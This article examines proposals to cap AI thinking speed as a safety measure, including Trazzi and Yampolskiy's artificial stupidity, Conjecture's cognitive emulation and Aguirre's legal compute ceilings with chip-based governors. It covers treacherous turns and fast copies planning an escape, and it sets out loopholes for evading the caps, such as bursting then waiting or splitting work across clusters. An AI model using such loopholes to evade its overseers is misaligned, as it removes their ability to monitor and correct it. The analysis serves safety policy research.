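# Capping AI thinking speed at human timescales as a safety measure

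## How fast AI systems think, and what a speed cap would limit

Capping AI thinking speed is a proposed safety measure in which developers, chipmakers or regulators would hold an AI system to a pace that people can follow, even if the hardware could run it much faster. Some proposals would limit how quickly a single model reasons, others would limit the computation a whole system may use each second, and others would leave the machine's speed alone but make it wait while a person checks its work. All of them respond to the worry that if a program does in a minute what takes an expert a week, the expert has very little time to object. Whether a cap would help depends on what it protects against, whether a developer could get the same work done by running many slow copies in parallel, and how much usefulness the developer gives up. Settling these questions requires knowing how fast current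 systems are, and "fast" can mean several things.

### One token after another

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, on average about three quarters of an English word. To write, the model runs all the text so far through its layers of arithmetic once, which engineers call a forward pass. This produces a set of probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) note in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that generating K tokens takes K runs of the model, one after the other.

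Reasoning uses the same loop. Recent models write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long in total, before they answer. Each step can build on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them in order.

A model's serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one running copy produces. Throughput is the total output of all the copies on given hardware, so it equals serial speed multiplied by the number of copies. A data centre running 1,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each has a throughput of 50,000 tokens a second, but each copy still produces only 50. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made the same point about forward passes in *How Fast Can We Perform a Forward Pass?* (2022). If 1,000 forward passes run in parallel and each takes a second, the time for a forward pass is still a second, not a millisecond.

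Latency, the time between a request and its response, can fall while serial speed stays the same. In *LLMs can be faster*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests running several short lines of reasoning in parallel and keeping the best, or preparing replies to a user's most likely answers before the user gives one.

### Human pace

Reading speed is the best-measured human yardstick. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The more familiar figure of 300 words a minute comes largely from tests on short, easy passages. At four tokens to three words, 238 words a minute is 317 tokens a minute, or 5.3 a second. Below, "human pace" means this rate, rounded to 5 tokens a second.

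The figure of 5 tokens a second for human pace is a reading rate, which suits the question of whether a person can follow what a machine is doing. For thinking, Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, used 380 words a minute, about 8 tokens a second, from a study of inner speech. But people think in clipped phrases, and the same study found that those phrases, spelled out as full sentences, came to roughly 4,200 words a minute. That is over 90 tokens a second, faster than most of the models in the table below. The conversion from words to tokens is also uncertain. The figure of 5 assumes four tokens to three words, but Steinhardt suspected that the true ratio was closer to three to two, or even two to one, which would raise human pace to 6 or 8 tokens a second. The figure of 5 is therefore accurate to within a factor of two, which is enough for most arguments about capping.

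Reading speed also has a firmer upper limit. Brysbaert cites a review by Rayner and colleagues explaining why nobody reads more than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding. That is about 22 tokens a second.

### Current speeds

Most of the figures below come from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed, price and ability of commercial models. Others appeared in two 2026 articles from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. The Mercury 2 figures appeared in the news tracker AI := Driven (2026).

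| Model (developer) | Tokens per second | Times human pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), maximum reasoning | 45 and 54, in two readings | 9 to 11 | Artificial Analysis, twice |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 53 and 80, in two readings | 11 to 16 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus*; Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 (2.5 times the lower reading) | 26 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
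| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 78 | 16 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* |
| Mercury 2 (Inception) | 655 measured, 1,009 claimed | 131 and 202 | AI := Driven |

The two readings for Opus 5 differ by half. Output speed varies with the provider's hardware and load, so any one number is a snapshot. The Mercury 2 figures are second-hand and date from early in the year. They also measure something slightly different, because Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts a whole stretch of text and refines it over several passes, so many of its tokens arrive together instead of one after another.

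Even so, the table shows that nobody can read along with an ordinary leading model as it writes. The slowest entry, 45 tokens a second, is about 2,000 words a minute, twice the maximum that Rayner and colleagues give for reading with understanding.

### Why tokens per second is a poor measure of thought

Some models do more work per token than others. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the older Sonnet 4.5 on a software repair test while writing 76 percent fewer tokens. If both models wrote tokens one after another at the same rate, Opus 4.5 would have finished in about a quarter of the time.

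A quick writer can also be slow to finish. Artificial Analysis timed Opus 5 at 80 tokens a second and 24.7 minutes per task on its standard set of tests. GPT-6 Astra writes more slowly, yet the same company has it taking 19.2 minutes. (The company revises its tests from time to time, so the two results may not come from an identical set.)

A model's writing speed is hard to compare with a person's. Steinhardt noted that models are wordy, so they use more words than people do for the same thinking. But some of what they write at full speed is computer code or referenced argument, which people produce far more slowly than ordinary prose. Models may also become less wordy. Gwern lists ways to shorten a model's reasoning: pruning useless branches, phrasing it more tersely, enlarging the vocabulary, or replacing written steps with the model's internal numerical representations, so that a long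 monologue fits into a few forward passes. A fixed limit in tokens per second would then allow more thought each year.

Processor clock speed is an even worse guide, because a single clock cycle does nothing useful alone. People sometimes conclude that AI thinks millions of times faster than we do because a modern AI chip runs at about a billion cycles a second, while the brain's synapses fire 1 to 100 times a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* rebuts this comparison using Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The A100 needs at least about 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices (the grids of numbers that hold a model's knowledge), and about 100 microseconds for a multiplication that uses the hardware efficiently. A typical large model has some 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each multiplication must wait for the previous one to finish. Two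 hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

That bound was never a law of nature. It assumed that the operator wanted full value from each chip.

### Speed against cost

An operator who accepts worse value for money can run a model faster, because of how chips use memory. For each forward pass, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers fixed by training) from memory, which is slow. Steinhardt's 2022 essay works through a small case with sixteen matrices on one A100. For a single request, fetching takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the chip calculates for about half a percent of the time. With 256 requests at once, fetching takes 350 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 400, so the chip serves all 256 in only slightly more time than it needs for one.

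Providers therefore batch requests together. The software engineer Sean Goedecke compares this to a bus service. A bus that left as soon as one passenger boarded would be quick for that passenger, but everyone else would wait for hours. Handling fewer requests at once makes each one faster but more expensive.

In the small case above, shrinking the batch alone saves little time. The large gains come from also spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip holds a smaller block of every matrix. If an operator divides the block's width, its height and the batch size each by k, every chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do per pass. Each chip's efficiency falls to 1/k of its former level, because fetching and communication take up a larger share of its time. The pass is therefore k³/k = k² times faster. Output per chip falls by a factor of k, so doubling the cost of a token would make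 the system four times as fast.

In June 2023 Steinhardt used this rule in a forecast for 2030. He expected models to run at about 5 times human speed by default, with a middle 50% interval of 0.5 to 20 times. With k = 5, an operator could then give up a factor of 5 in throughput to run a model 25 times faster, at 125 times human speed. On fixed hardware, one copy at that speed would replace 125 slower ones.

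AI systems reached the default speed he predicted more than three years early. His central guess was five times human speed, which is about 42 tokens a second if humans think at 500 tokens a minute, as he assumes. GPT-4 ran at 8 tokens a second when he had it measured in April 2023, and the ordinary leading models of late 2026 run at 45 to 80.

The k² rule has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* agrees that speed would quadruple with each doubling of cost if messages between chips were instant, but they aren't. On a common Nvidia system, the exchange that combines results across chips takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. A model with 100 layers and two such exchanges per layer would spend at least 6 milliseconds per token on them, so it could not exceed about 167 tokens a second however many chips it ran on. (Steinhardt's derivation explicitly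 set latency aside.) Epoch AI calls this limit crucial for understanding why providers do not serve models much faster. It also found that speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size and rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A model four times as large runs about half as fast, and would need eight times the memory bandwidth to make up the difference.

Commercial products also show real but limited speed gains. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 ran at up to 2.5 times the normal speed, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, at a higher price per token.

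Speculative decoding, introduced by Leviathan and colleagues, is one inexpensive way around the limit. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The output keeps the large model's quality, and Epoch AI estimates that the technique can double speed at no extra cost. Anyone who bases a cap on today's hardware should expect uncapped speeds to keep rising, though probably not as fast as the k² rule implies.

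### Speed as one form of superintelligence

Worry about machine speed is older than language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a mind could far surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together outperform any present organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than other animals.

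His example of speed is a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it, because one of our minutes would feel like about a week.

No present language model comes near ten thousand times human pace, which is 50,000 tokens a second, or some 75 times the measured speed of Mercury 2. Language models also differ from people in more than speed. They fail at things people find easy and do well at things people find hard, which is why Steinhardt preferred the term "sped-up worker" to sped-up person. But even at ten times human pace, people would struggle to keep up with a model's output. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second for an hour produces 180,000 tokens, or about 135,000 words, the length of a long novel. An average reader would need more than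 nine hours to read it.

### Three kinds of cap, four claims

A serial-speed cap limits how fast any one copy of a model may reason, for instance to 5 tokens a second. It directly restricts what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, but it does not limit the number of copies.

A total-compute cap limits the computation per second that a whole AI system may use, however many copies it runs. The natural unit is FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The operator can still choose between running one fast copy and many slow ones. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the human brain at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a leading model of its day at 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token. On those figures, even a cap set at one brain's worth of computation would allow 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

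Review pacing requires an AI system to stop after each stage of its work until a person has checked what it has done so far. It does not limit how fast the system works within a stage.

Advocates of these caps claim four protections for them, and not every advocate claims all four.

The most common claim is that a slower system gives people time to notice a problem and step in. If an AI system started to copy itself or attack a network at human pace, its operators might catch it partway through, but at ten times that pace they would find only the result.

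A speed cap would also let people read the output in full. At 5 tokens a second, one attentive reader can just keep up with one copy of the model, so a supervisor would not have to rely on samples, summaries or a second AI system to know what it wrote.

A slower system would also have done less by the time anyone first checks on it, even if nobody was watching while it worked. In an hour, a system running at 50 tokens a second produces a novel's worth of text, while a capped copy would produce about 13,500 words and take correspondingly fewer actions.

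The last claim is that a speed cap would slow AI research by slowing the AI systems that do part of it. These systems now help build their successors, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, AI could improve faster than companies and governments can test it.

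## A proposal to give AI human limits: Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018

The human brain is an obvious reference point for setting a speed cap. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term stunting for the general method of limiting an AI system's intellectual abilities or the information it can reach, for instance by running it on slow hardware or with little memory. A summary of the book published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists stunting as one of four ways to limit what an AI system can do. Developers would need to apply any of them before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards they might be unable to constrain it.

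Bostrom also saw a dilemma in deciding how much to stunt a system, because one stunted too little may work out how to improve itself and escape its developers' control, while one stunted too much is useless.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed limiting AI to human ability. They call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task if its developers have deliberately limited it to match what a person can do. They wanted to limit artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the whole range of intellectual work people do, so that it would be at most as capable as an average person.

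### The limits and their numbers

The paper goes through the resources a mind uses, looks for an estimate of what people have, and recommends a limit for the machine.

| Resource | Estimate for people | Recommended limit for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ bits, at one bit per synapse | About 10 Mb; more than 10 Gb is unsafe |
| Working memory | 7 items, give or take 2 | Two or three pointers to stored items |
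| Memory access | No clear estimate | Slower than human recall; no figure |
| Processing | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image; longer for harder choices | Artificial delays that grow with the difficulty of the choice |
| Clock speed | Brain rhythms of 5 to 80 cycles a second; neurons peak at about 200 | No figure |
| Operations per second | At most 10¹⁷ | No more than a person's, though this is not enough alone |

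The storage limit is far below the brain's capacity. Trazzi and Yampolskiy took the 10 Mb from Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that a store of 10⁷ binary digits was practicable even with the technology of the day. They treat this as enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation, but Turing said only that he would be surprised if that took more than 10⁹. They chose the 10 Gb ceiling because the compressed text of English Wikipedia came to about 12 Gb, and they thought a machine carrying all of that would have superhuman knowledge. (Turing was counting bits, while the Wikipedia comparison only makes sense in bytes, which are eight times larger.)

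For working memory, Trazzi and Yampolskiy borrowed a model of human calculation from the computer scientist Manuel Blum. It has a large memory store and a very small one, which holds only the addresses of a few items in the large one.

The processing delays follow Hick's law, a finding from psychology that the time a person takes to choose rises in proportion to the entropy of the options. Entropy measures the uncertainty of the choice in bits. Two equally likely options have one bit of entropy and eight have three, so a delay proportional to entropy would be three times as long for eight options as for two.

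Trazzi and Yampolskiy considered and rejected a clock speed of about 10 cycles a second, which is close to the brain's rhythms. Because the brain does far more in parallel on each cycle than a conventional processor, a computer that slow might never show human-level intelligence in real time. They suggested that researchers first measure how often thoughts refresh in the brain, or else build AGI on hardware that resembles a brain.

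### Biases and deliberate mistakes

Much of the paper is about limits other than speed. The term "artificial stupidity" comes from chatbots whose programmers had them make typing errors to seem human. One of these, Eugene Goostman, posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian with shaky English and convinced 33 percent of the judges in a contest that it was human. Video game designers also handicap computer-controlled enemies. They make an enemy miss its first shot because perfect aim would spoil the player's fun. They also make enemies move before firing, which works like a speed cap because it gives the player time to realise that a fight has started.

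Trazzi and Yampolskiy also list 14 human biases that might make AGI safer. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things will take, is meant to keep AGI from planning a successful takeover. Functional fixedness, the tendency to use objects only for their usual purpose, is meant to keep it from hacking anything.

These suggestions are much weaker than the hardware limits. Underestimating how long things take does not stop people from staging coups. Conservatism, another bias on the list, would preserve an AGI's initial values whether they were good or bad, and confirmation bias would strengthen harmful beliefs as readily as helpful ones. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of the biases cause irrational behaviour and that developers should add them with caution. None of the biases specifies how fast the system may run.

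### From "no faster than a human" to "safer"

The argument for the limits has four steps:

1. Without deliberate limits, AGI could become superintelligent, and people could lose control of it.
2. If developers hold its hardware to human levels, it cannot think faster than a person.
3. Limits in its software can stop it from outthinking people in other ways, rewriting itself or buying more computing power.
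4. An AGI of merely human intelligence could not talk people into removing these limits.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy take the worry about losing control, which motivates the whole field, largely from Bostrom. The claim about hardware is easier to check.

A limit on operations per second caps total compute, and one set at the paper's 10¹⁷ would be very loose. On the figures given earlier for a leading language model, it would allow 100,000 to a million tokens a second. That is at least 20,000 times human pace, and the operator could divide it among any number of copies. The paper also cites a much lower estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which it gives as 100 MIPS (million instructions per second). This is almost certainly a slip, since Moravec's well-known figure is 100 *million* MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Even a limit of 10¹⁴ would allow 100 to 1,000 tokens a second.

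Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that better algorithms would weaken the cap further. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and nothing guarantees that it does them efficiently, so AGI might get far more out of each operation. They conclude that limiting operations is not enough on its own, and that developers would also have to specify the system's algorithms and structure. In current models, training produces those algorithms rather than developers writing them, and nobody can yet read most of them. Efficiency also keeps improving, as Claude Opus 4.5's reported token savings over Sonnet 4.5 suggest, so a fixed limit would probably allow more work each year.

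According to the forum post *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, its author and the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Byrnes have each estimated that a high-end personal computer could probably run AGI. These are guesses about software that nobody has written, but if they are right, a regulator who relied on hardware limits would have to restrict home computers.

The limit on memory access is more promising than the limit on operations, although the paper gives no figure for it. If a language model fills the permitted 10 gigabytes of storage and its memory delivers 10 gigabytes a second, the paper's figure for a typical computer, fetching the parameters for each token takes at least a second. One copy could then write at most one token a second, a fifth of human pace. A cap on memory speed would therefore cap serial speed. It would limit throughput much less, because the chip can serve many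 requests with each fetch. A developer could also regain serial speed by making the model smaller.

The software limits are more of an assumption than a proposal. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest forbidding AGI to rewrite its own code, or encrypting the code to make it harder to change. They admit in their conclusion that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult. It might also conflict with corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

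The claim about persuasion is the weakest. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reason that an AGI with human intelligence would lack what Bostrom calls social manipulation superpowers. But people of ordinary intelligence often talk others into foolish things, and some do it for a living. The argument is also circular because it relies on human-level intelligence to keep the AGI from removing its limits, and on those limits to keep its intelligence at human level.

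### A human-speed mind that never sleeps

Suppose every limit held. The system would still differ from a person in ways that matter for safety.

An AI limited to human speed would not need sleep, and nothing in the paper's list of limits makes it rest. A person with a full-time job works about 40 hours a week, while a machine can work all 168, so it would do more than four times as much at the same speed. It would also work through nights and weekends, when its supervisors were least likely to be watching.

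Trazzi and Yampolskiy tried to address the problem of perfect recall, and their storage limit would help. A 10-gigabyte limit allows 10 billion parameters at one byte each, which rules out the largest language models. But a model of that size can still hold more facts than any person remembers, and it does not forget them.

The system could also be copied. Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI company Conjecture, combined these advantages in an interview with Clearer Thinking, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He asked the host to imagine a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann that never sleeps, has read every book, feels no mercy and reasons ten times as fast as a person. Someone then makes a thousand copies and tells them to make as much money as possible. Leahy thought that they could probably destroy the world, or at least start a world war.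 His prediction is speculative, but a speed cap would remove only the tenfold speed from the advantages he described.

So a human-speed mind does not stay within human bounds, but the limits could slow each copy down and give supervisors more time to react. Trazzi and Yampolskiy come close to this argument when they propose an interface that shows supervisors which processes are running, when, and how much computing power each uses, with logs that the AGI cannot erase. They hope this would expose a treacherous turn, Bostrom's term for what happens when an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Logs are much more useful if people have time to read them, but the paper defends its speed limits mainly as a way to keep AGI from becoming too capable.

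### Whether anyone would want one

Trazzi and Yampolskiy respond to Bostrom's dilemma by aiming for human-level AI, on the assumption that people are both useful and manageable. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to build a system that works under such heavy constraints and still has general intelligence. Their design also covers only AGI that uses neural networks to imitate the parts of the brain, and it offers no route to a safe superintelligence.

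The proposal also has an economic problem. One human-level system running at human speed does roughly the work of one new employee, but companies want AI largely because it can run all night, in thousands of copies, and faster than their staff. The more of these advantages a developer gives up for safety, the less reason customers have to pay for its product. A developer that adopted the paper's storage limit today could not run a leading model at all.

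Competitors need not accept the same limits. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares stunting to slowing down AI research. It gives people time to look for better solutions, but an unconstrained AI will overtake the stunted one as soon as someone else is less careful. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, because a limited system might be nearly as useful as an unlimited one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

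Yampolskiy returned to the idea in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020), which contrasts two paradigms for long-term AI safety, artificial stupidity and "eternal creativity". The two share many near-term measures and an emphasis on the need for approaches that take account of emotion as well as reasoning, but their long-term solutions differ fundamentally. The paper presents the contrast to encourage debate. Its own classification of AI risks distinguishes systems by whether they can consciously create and understand explanations, rather than by speed or computing power. On this account, so far only people can do this, and a faster machine would count as a different kind of system only if it could too.

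### Cognitive emulation: human reasoning without a speed limit

In February 2023 Conjecture published *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal that sounds much like artificial stupidity. It calls for AI systems that reason as people do, so that a chess program, for example, would be good at chess for the same reasons a person is. Conjecture wanted software that reproduces human patterns of thought in a way people can follow, without simulating neurons. The software would use as little "Magic" as possible, the company's term for computation that works without anyone knowing why. The systems would stay within human levels of ability.

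Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) proposes limits on the manner and level of a system's reasoning, but not on its speed. Its design rules are to avoid ever more intelligent models, autonomous agents and swarms, large black boxes, and systems trained end to end by a process nobody understands. A person stays involved and can intervene, which resembles review pacing, but the rules do not specify how often the system must stop and wait.

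Leahy's interview makes the omission clearer. He first described the goal as a system as smart as a human and no smarter. The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that even an old chess computer beats people at chess. Leahy then offered a better description, a system that solves problems the way humans do. He expected it to be superhuman in some respects, such as not needing sleep. A user would gain the equivalent of about a thousand extra human-level minds, not one mind a thousand times smarter. The system could not invent any technology that von Neumann could not have invented.

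Leahy's main safeguard is a record of the reasoning behind each result, which would let users check the evidence and logic for any step. But if the system ran far above human pace, they could not check every step. One reader who commented on Conjecture's proposal worried that someone could run many of these systems at high speed, in effect creating a civilisation with thousands of years to plan its escape. Leahy himself recognised a similar danger, warning that people would die if someone put such a system in an unsupervised loop and told it to build nanotechnology.

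The company has since recast the idea as "cognitive software". In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) argue that engineers should develop, test and maintain AI as they would any other software, instead of treating it as a brain in a box. They object that developers can make current AI more capable without learning how it works. Running the same model more slowly would not give developers that understanding.

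## A legal ceiling on computation per second: Aguirre, 2025

Trazzi and Yampolskiy left it to developers to hold their machines to human limits, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to set a limit by law. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against building AI that matches top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes limiting the total computation behind any output of an AI system, including training, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which any system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Companies would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to a regulator.

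The running limit caps the total computation of a whole system of connected neural networks and the software around them. Aguirre wants it mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He does not expect it to stop lesser systems from doing serious harm, and calls it "a somewhat blunt tool" for that purpose. For those systems he relies on strict legal liability and licensing.

The reporting threshold is equivalent to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Aguirre's footnote, so the ceiling is equivalent to about 100,000. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost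 about $3 billion.

Aguirre's footnote also equates the reporting threshold with 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That would make a B200 ten times as fast as an H100, probably because the B200 figure counts less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster. A legal limit would need a fixed rule for counting operations. Scher and colleagues propose using the larger of two counts: the operations themselves or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic.

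### From 10 petaFLOP/s to 100,000

*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) had earlier called for a limit on how fast a neural network may run. The first version of that essay, from November 2023, gave the limit as M petaFLOP/s and left M open (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). The revised version used an example limit of 10 petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is much lower than the 2025 limit.

A limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s was close to what Aguirre thought a machine needed to keep up with a person. He took 7 tokens a second as the speed of human thought and used leaked information to put the computation GPT-4 needed for each token at 560 trillion FLOP. Multiplying the two gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On these figures, the limit would have held GPT-4 to about 18 tokens a second.

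But the leaked figure looks a thousand times too large. For each token, a language model does about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per parameter it uses. At 560 trillion operations a token, GPT-4 would have used 280 trillion parameters at once, but Aguirre estimates that the largest models have trillions of parameters. If the figure were 560 billion operations a token, the 2024 limit would have allowed about 18,000 tokens a second.

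By 2025 the proposed ceiling had risen 10,000-fold, to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Reasoning models may explain the change. Aguirre estimated that OpenAI's o3 spent 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person, o3 would have to run at about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same as the new ceiling. If the ceiling came from this estimate, it reflects human pace for one very computation-heavy way of solving puzzles. Ordinary text takes much less computation, so a model running at the ceiling could process it much faster.

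### What the ceiling allows

Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, on any one token. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would allow about 500 million tokens a second. At the human pace of 5 tokens a second, that is enough for about 100 million simultaneous streams of text.

| Limit in FLOP/s | Tokens per second | Streams at human pace | H100 chips at full rated speed |
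|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (Aguirre's ceiling) | 500 million | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (his reporting threshold) | 5 million | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁶ (his 2024 example) | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10¹² (human pace) | 5 | 1 | 0.001 |

These are upper bounds, because real chips spend much of their time fetching data instead of calculating. Even so, the ceiling is far too high to hold AI to human timescales. It has no effect on serial speed, since a model of this size writing at 655 tokens a second, the measured speed of Mercury 2, would use about a millionth of the allowance. It also doesn't keep one system's total output low enough for people to review. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and a single system under the ceiling could run 20,000 streams for each of them.

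Aguirre's rule would bar any company from running more than about 100,000 H100-equivalents at full capacity on one connected problem. In 2025, Scher and colleagues counted data centres with more hardware than that among the very largest, so the rule would have little effect on most developers. A company that stayed at or below a tenth of each cap could also claim an exemption from strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its system causes, even if it was not at fault.

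Holding the example model to human pace would require a ceiling of 5 × 2 × 10¹¹, or 10¹² FLOP/s, a hundred million times lower than Aguirre's. A single H100 runs about a thousand times faster than this ceiling. Aguirre gives the speed of the RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card, as 330 trillion FLOP/s, or 330 times the ceiling, so enforcement through hardware would again have to reach home computers.

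The low ceiling would also make the model much less useful, because reading takes computation too. At 10¹² FLOP/s, the model would need more than five hours to read a 100,000-token document before it could start writing. No single ceiling would hold every model to human pace. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need 10¹³ FLOP/s to run at that pace, but the same limit would let the smaller model write at 50 tokens a second.

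### Which copies count together

Whether a developer could avoid the ceiling with parallel copies depends on what counts as one system. *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* settle this by cause and effect, using three definitions:

- The **compute causal graph** of an output contains every digital computation that could have changed the output by coming out differently. It takes in the model's work on the answer, its training, and the work of any other AI that supplied data or input. The chain stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input.
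- **Output compute** is all the computation in that graph.
- The **inference compute rate** is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model. If each copy answers a different customer, no copy's work affects another's answer, so the copies count separately. The company could serve any number of customers this way without approaching the ceiling. If the copies write a program together and read one another's drafts, nearly every computation could change the final program, so all 1,000 count together. They also count together if they work separately all day and one of them merges the results in the evening, because the merged result depends on all of them.

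On paper, the definition handles copies well. It covers a large team of cooperating agents, which a serial-speed cap would miss, without restricting customer service.

The rule about people is easier to exploit because the appendixes do not define a significant change. A manager who rewrites the instructions between two stages of a project restarts the count, which rewards companies for keeping people involved, much as review pacing would. But a company could also pay someone to reword a paragraph at every handover. The appendixes also leave open what counts as one output. If it is a finished report instead of a single token, a system could run at ten times the ceiling for an hour, wait nine hours, and deliver the report within the legal average.

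The definition can also be too broad. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that an earlier computation matters unless they have a clear reason to think otherwise. Two unrelated AI assistants might then count as one system if they edit the same database or if one reads web pages the other wrote.

The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on each output also restricts how long a system can work before a person has to step in. At the top speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a system would reach the limit in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, minus whatever its training had used. A model trained right up to the limit could not run at all. Aguirre may not have meant this, since his table of risk levels applies the 10²⁷ limit only to training.

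### Enforcement through the chips

Aguirre would enforce both ceilings through hardware, because very few companies make it. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch advanced chips, another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, and a handful, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how the rules could come into force:

1. The US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
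2. Within about a year, it requires companies to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and chip makers to build controls into their products. Any cluster with fast internal connections and a capacity of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s then needs regular permission from a remote "governor", who receives usage data and requests for more computation.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate a treaty. It creates an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and members restrict chip exports to countries that stay out.
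4. The chips report to the agency directly. The agency agrees limits with the members, which give them legal force, and it can lower or raise them later.

The governor would usually be the chip's manufacturer, though Aguirre suggests several governors could share control. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages and prove its identity. The governor would send back a licence for a set amount of use, measured in time, FLOP or perhaps tokens. When the allowance ran out, the chip would need a new licence, so a governor could switch off a model by refusing a new one.

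These allowances limit speed only if they are small. A daily allowance at the ceiling rate would be 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company with a large enough cluster could use it all in an hour by running at 24 times the permitted speed.

Each chip could also carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. These lists would work better against secret training than against cooperating copies. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Cooperating copies can exchange plain text, and a copy writing 50 tokens per second sends only a few hundred bytes per second. Ten clusters in ten cities, each below the ceiling, could share a project over ordinary internet lines. They would be one system by Aguirre's definition, but a governor who sees only usage totals couldn't tell that they were working together.

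Aguirre also lists a "speed limit" that would prevent a model from running faster than a governor allows. This could be a true serial-speed cap, but he gives no number for it. He suggests enforcing it with a short list of permitted connections or "by more sophisticated means". A short list would slow models somewhat, since providers speed them up by spreading them over more chips. But it would mostly affect the fastest services, because leading models already write faster than people can read, even on the hardware that providers find economical. A circuit that slows the chip itself, like one designed at Princeton in 2026, would limit speed more directly.

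Aguirre's earlier proposal, in *Close the Gates*, comes closer to human pace. It would require a minimum time between successive computations in any system that had already used more than a set amount of computation. If each run of the model counts as one computation, a minimum of a fifth of a second would limit every copy to 5 tokens a second, however many chips it used. A developer also bound by the 10²⁰ ceiling could still run 100 million of these copies.

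### Cheaper chips, better algorithms and weak locks

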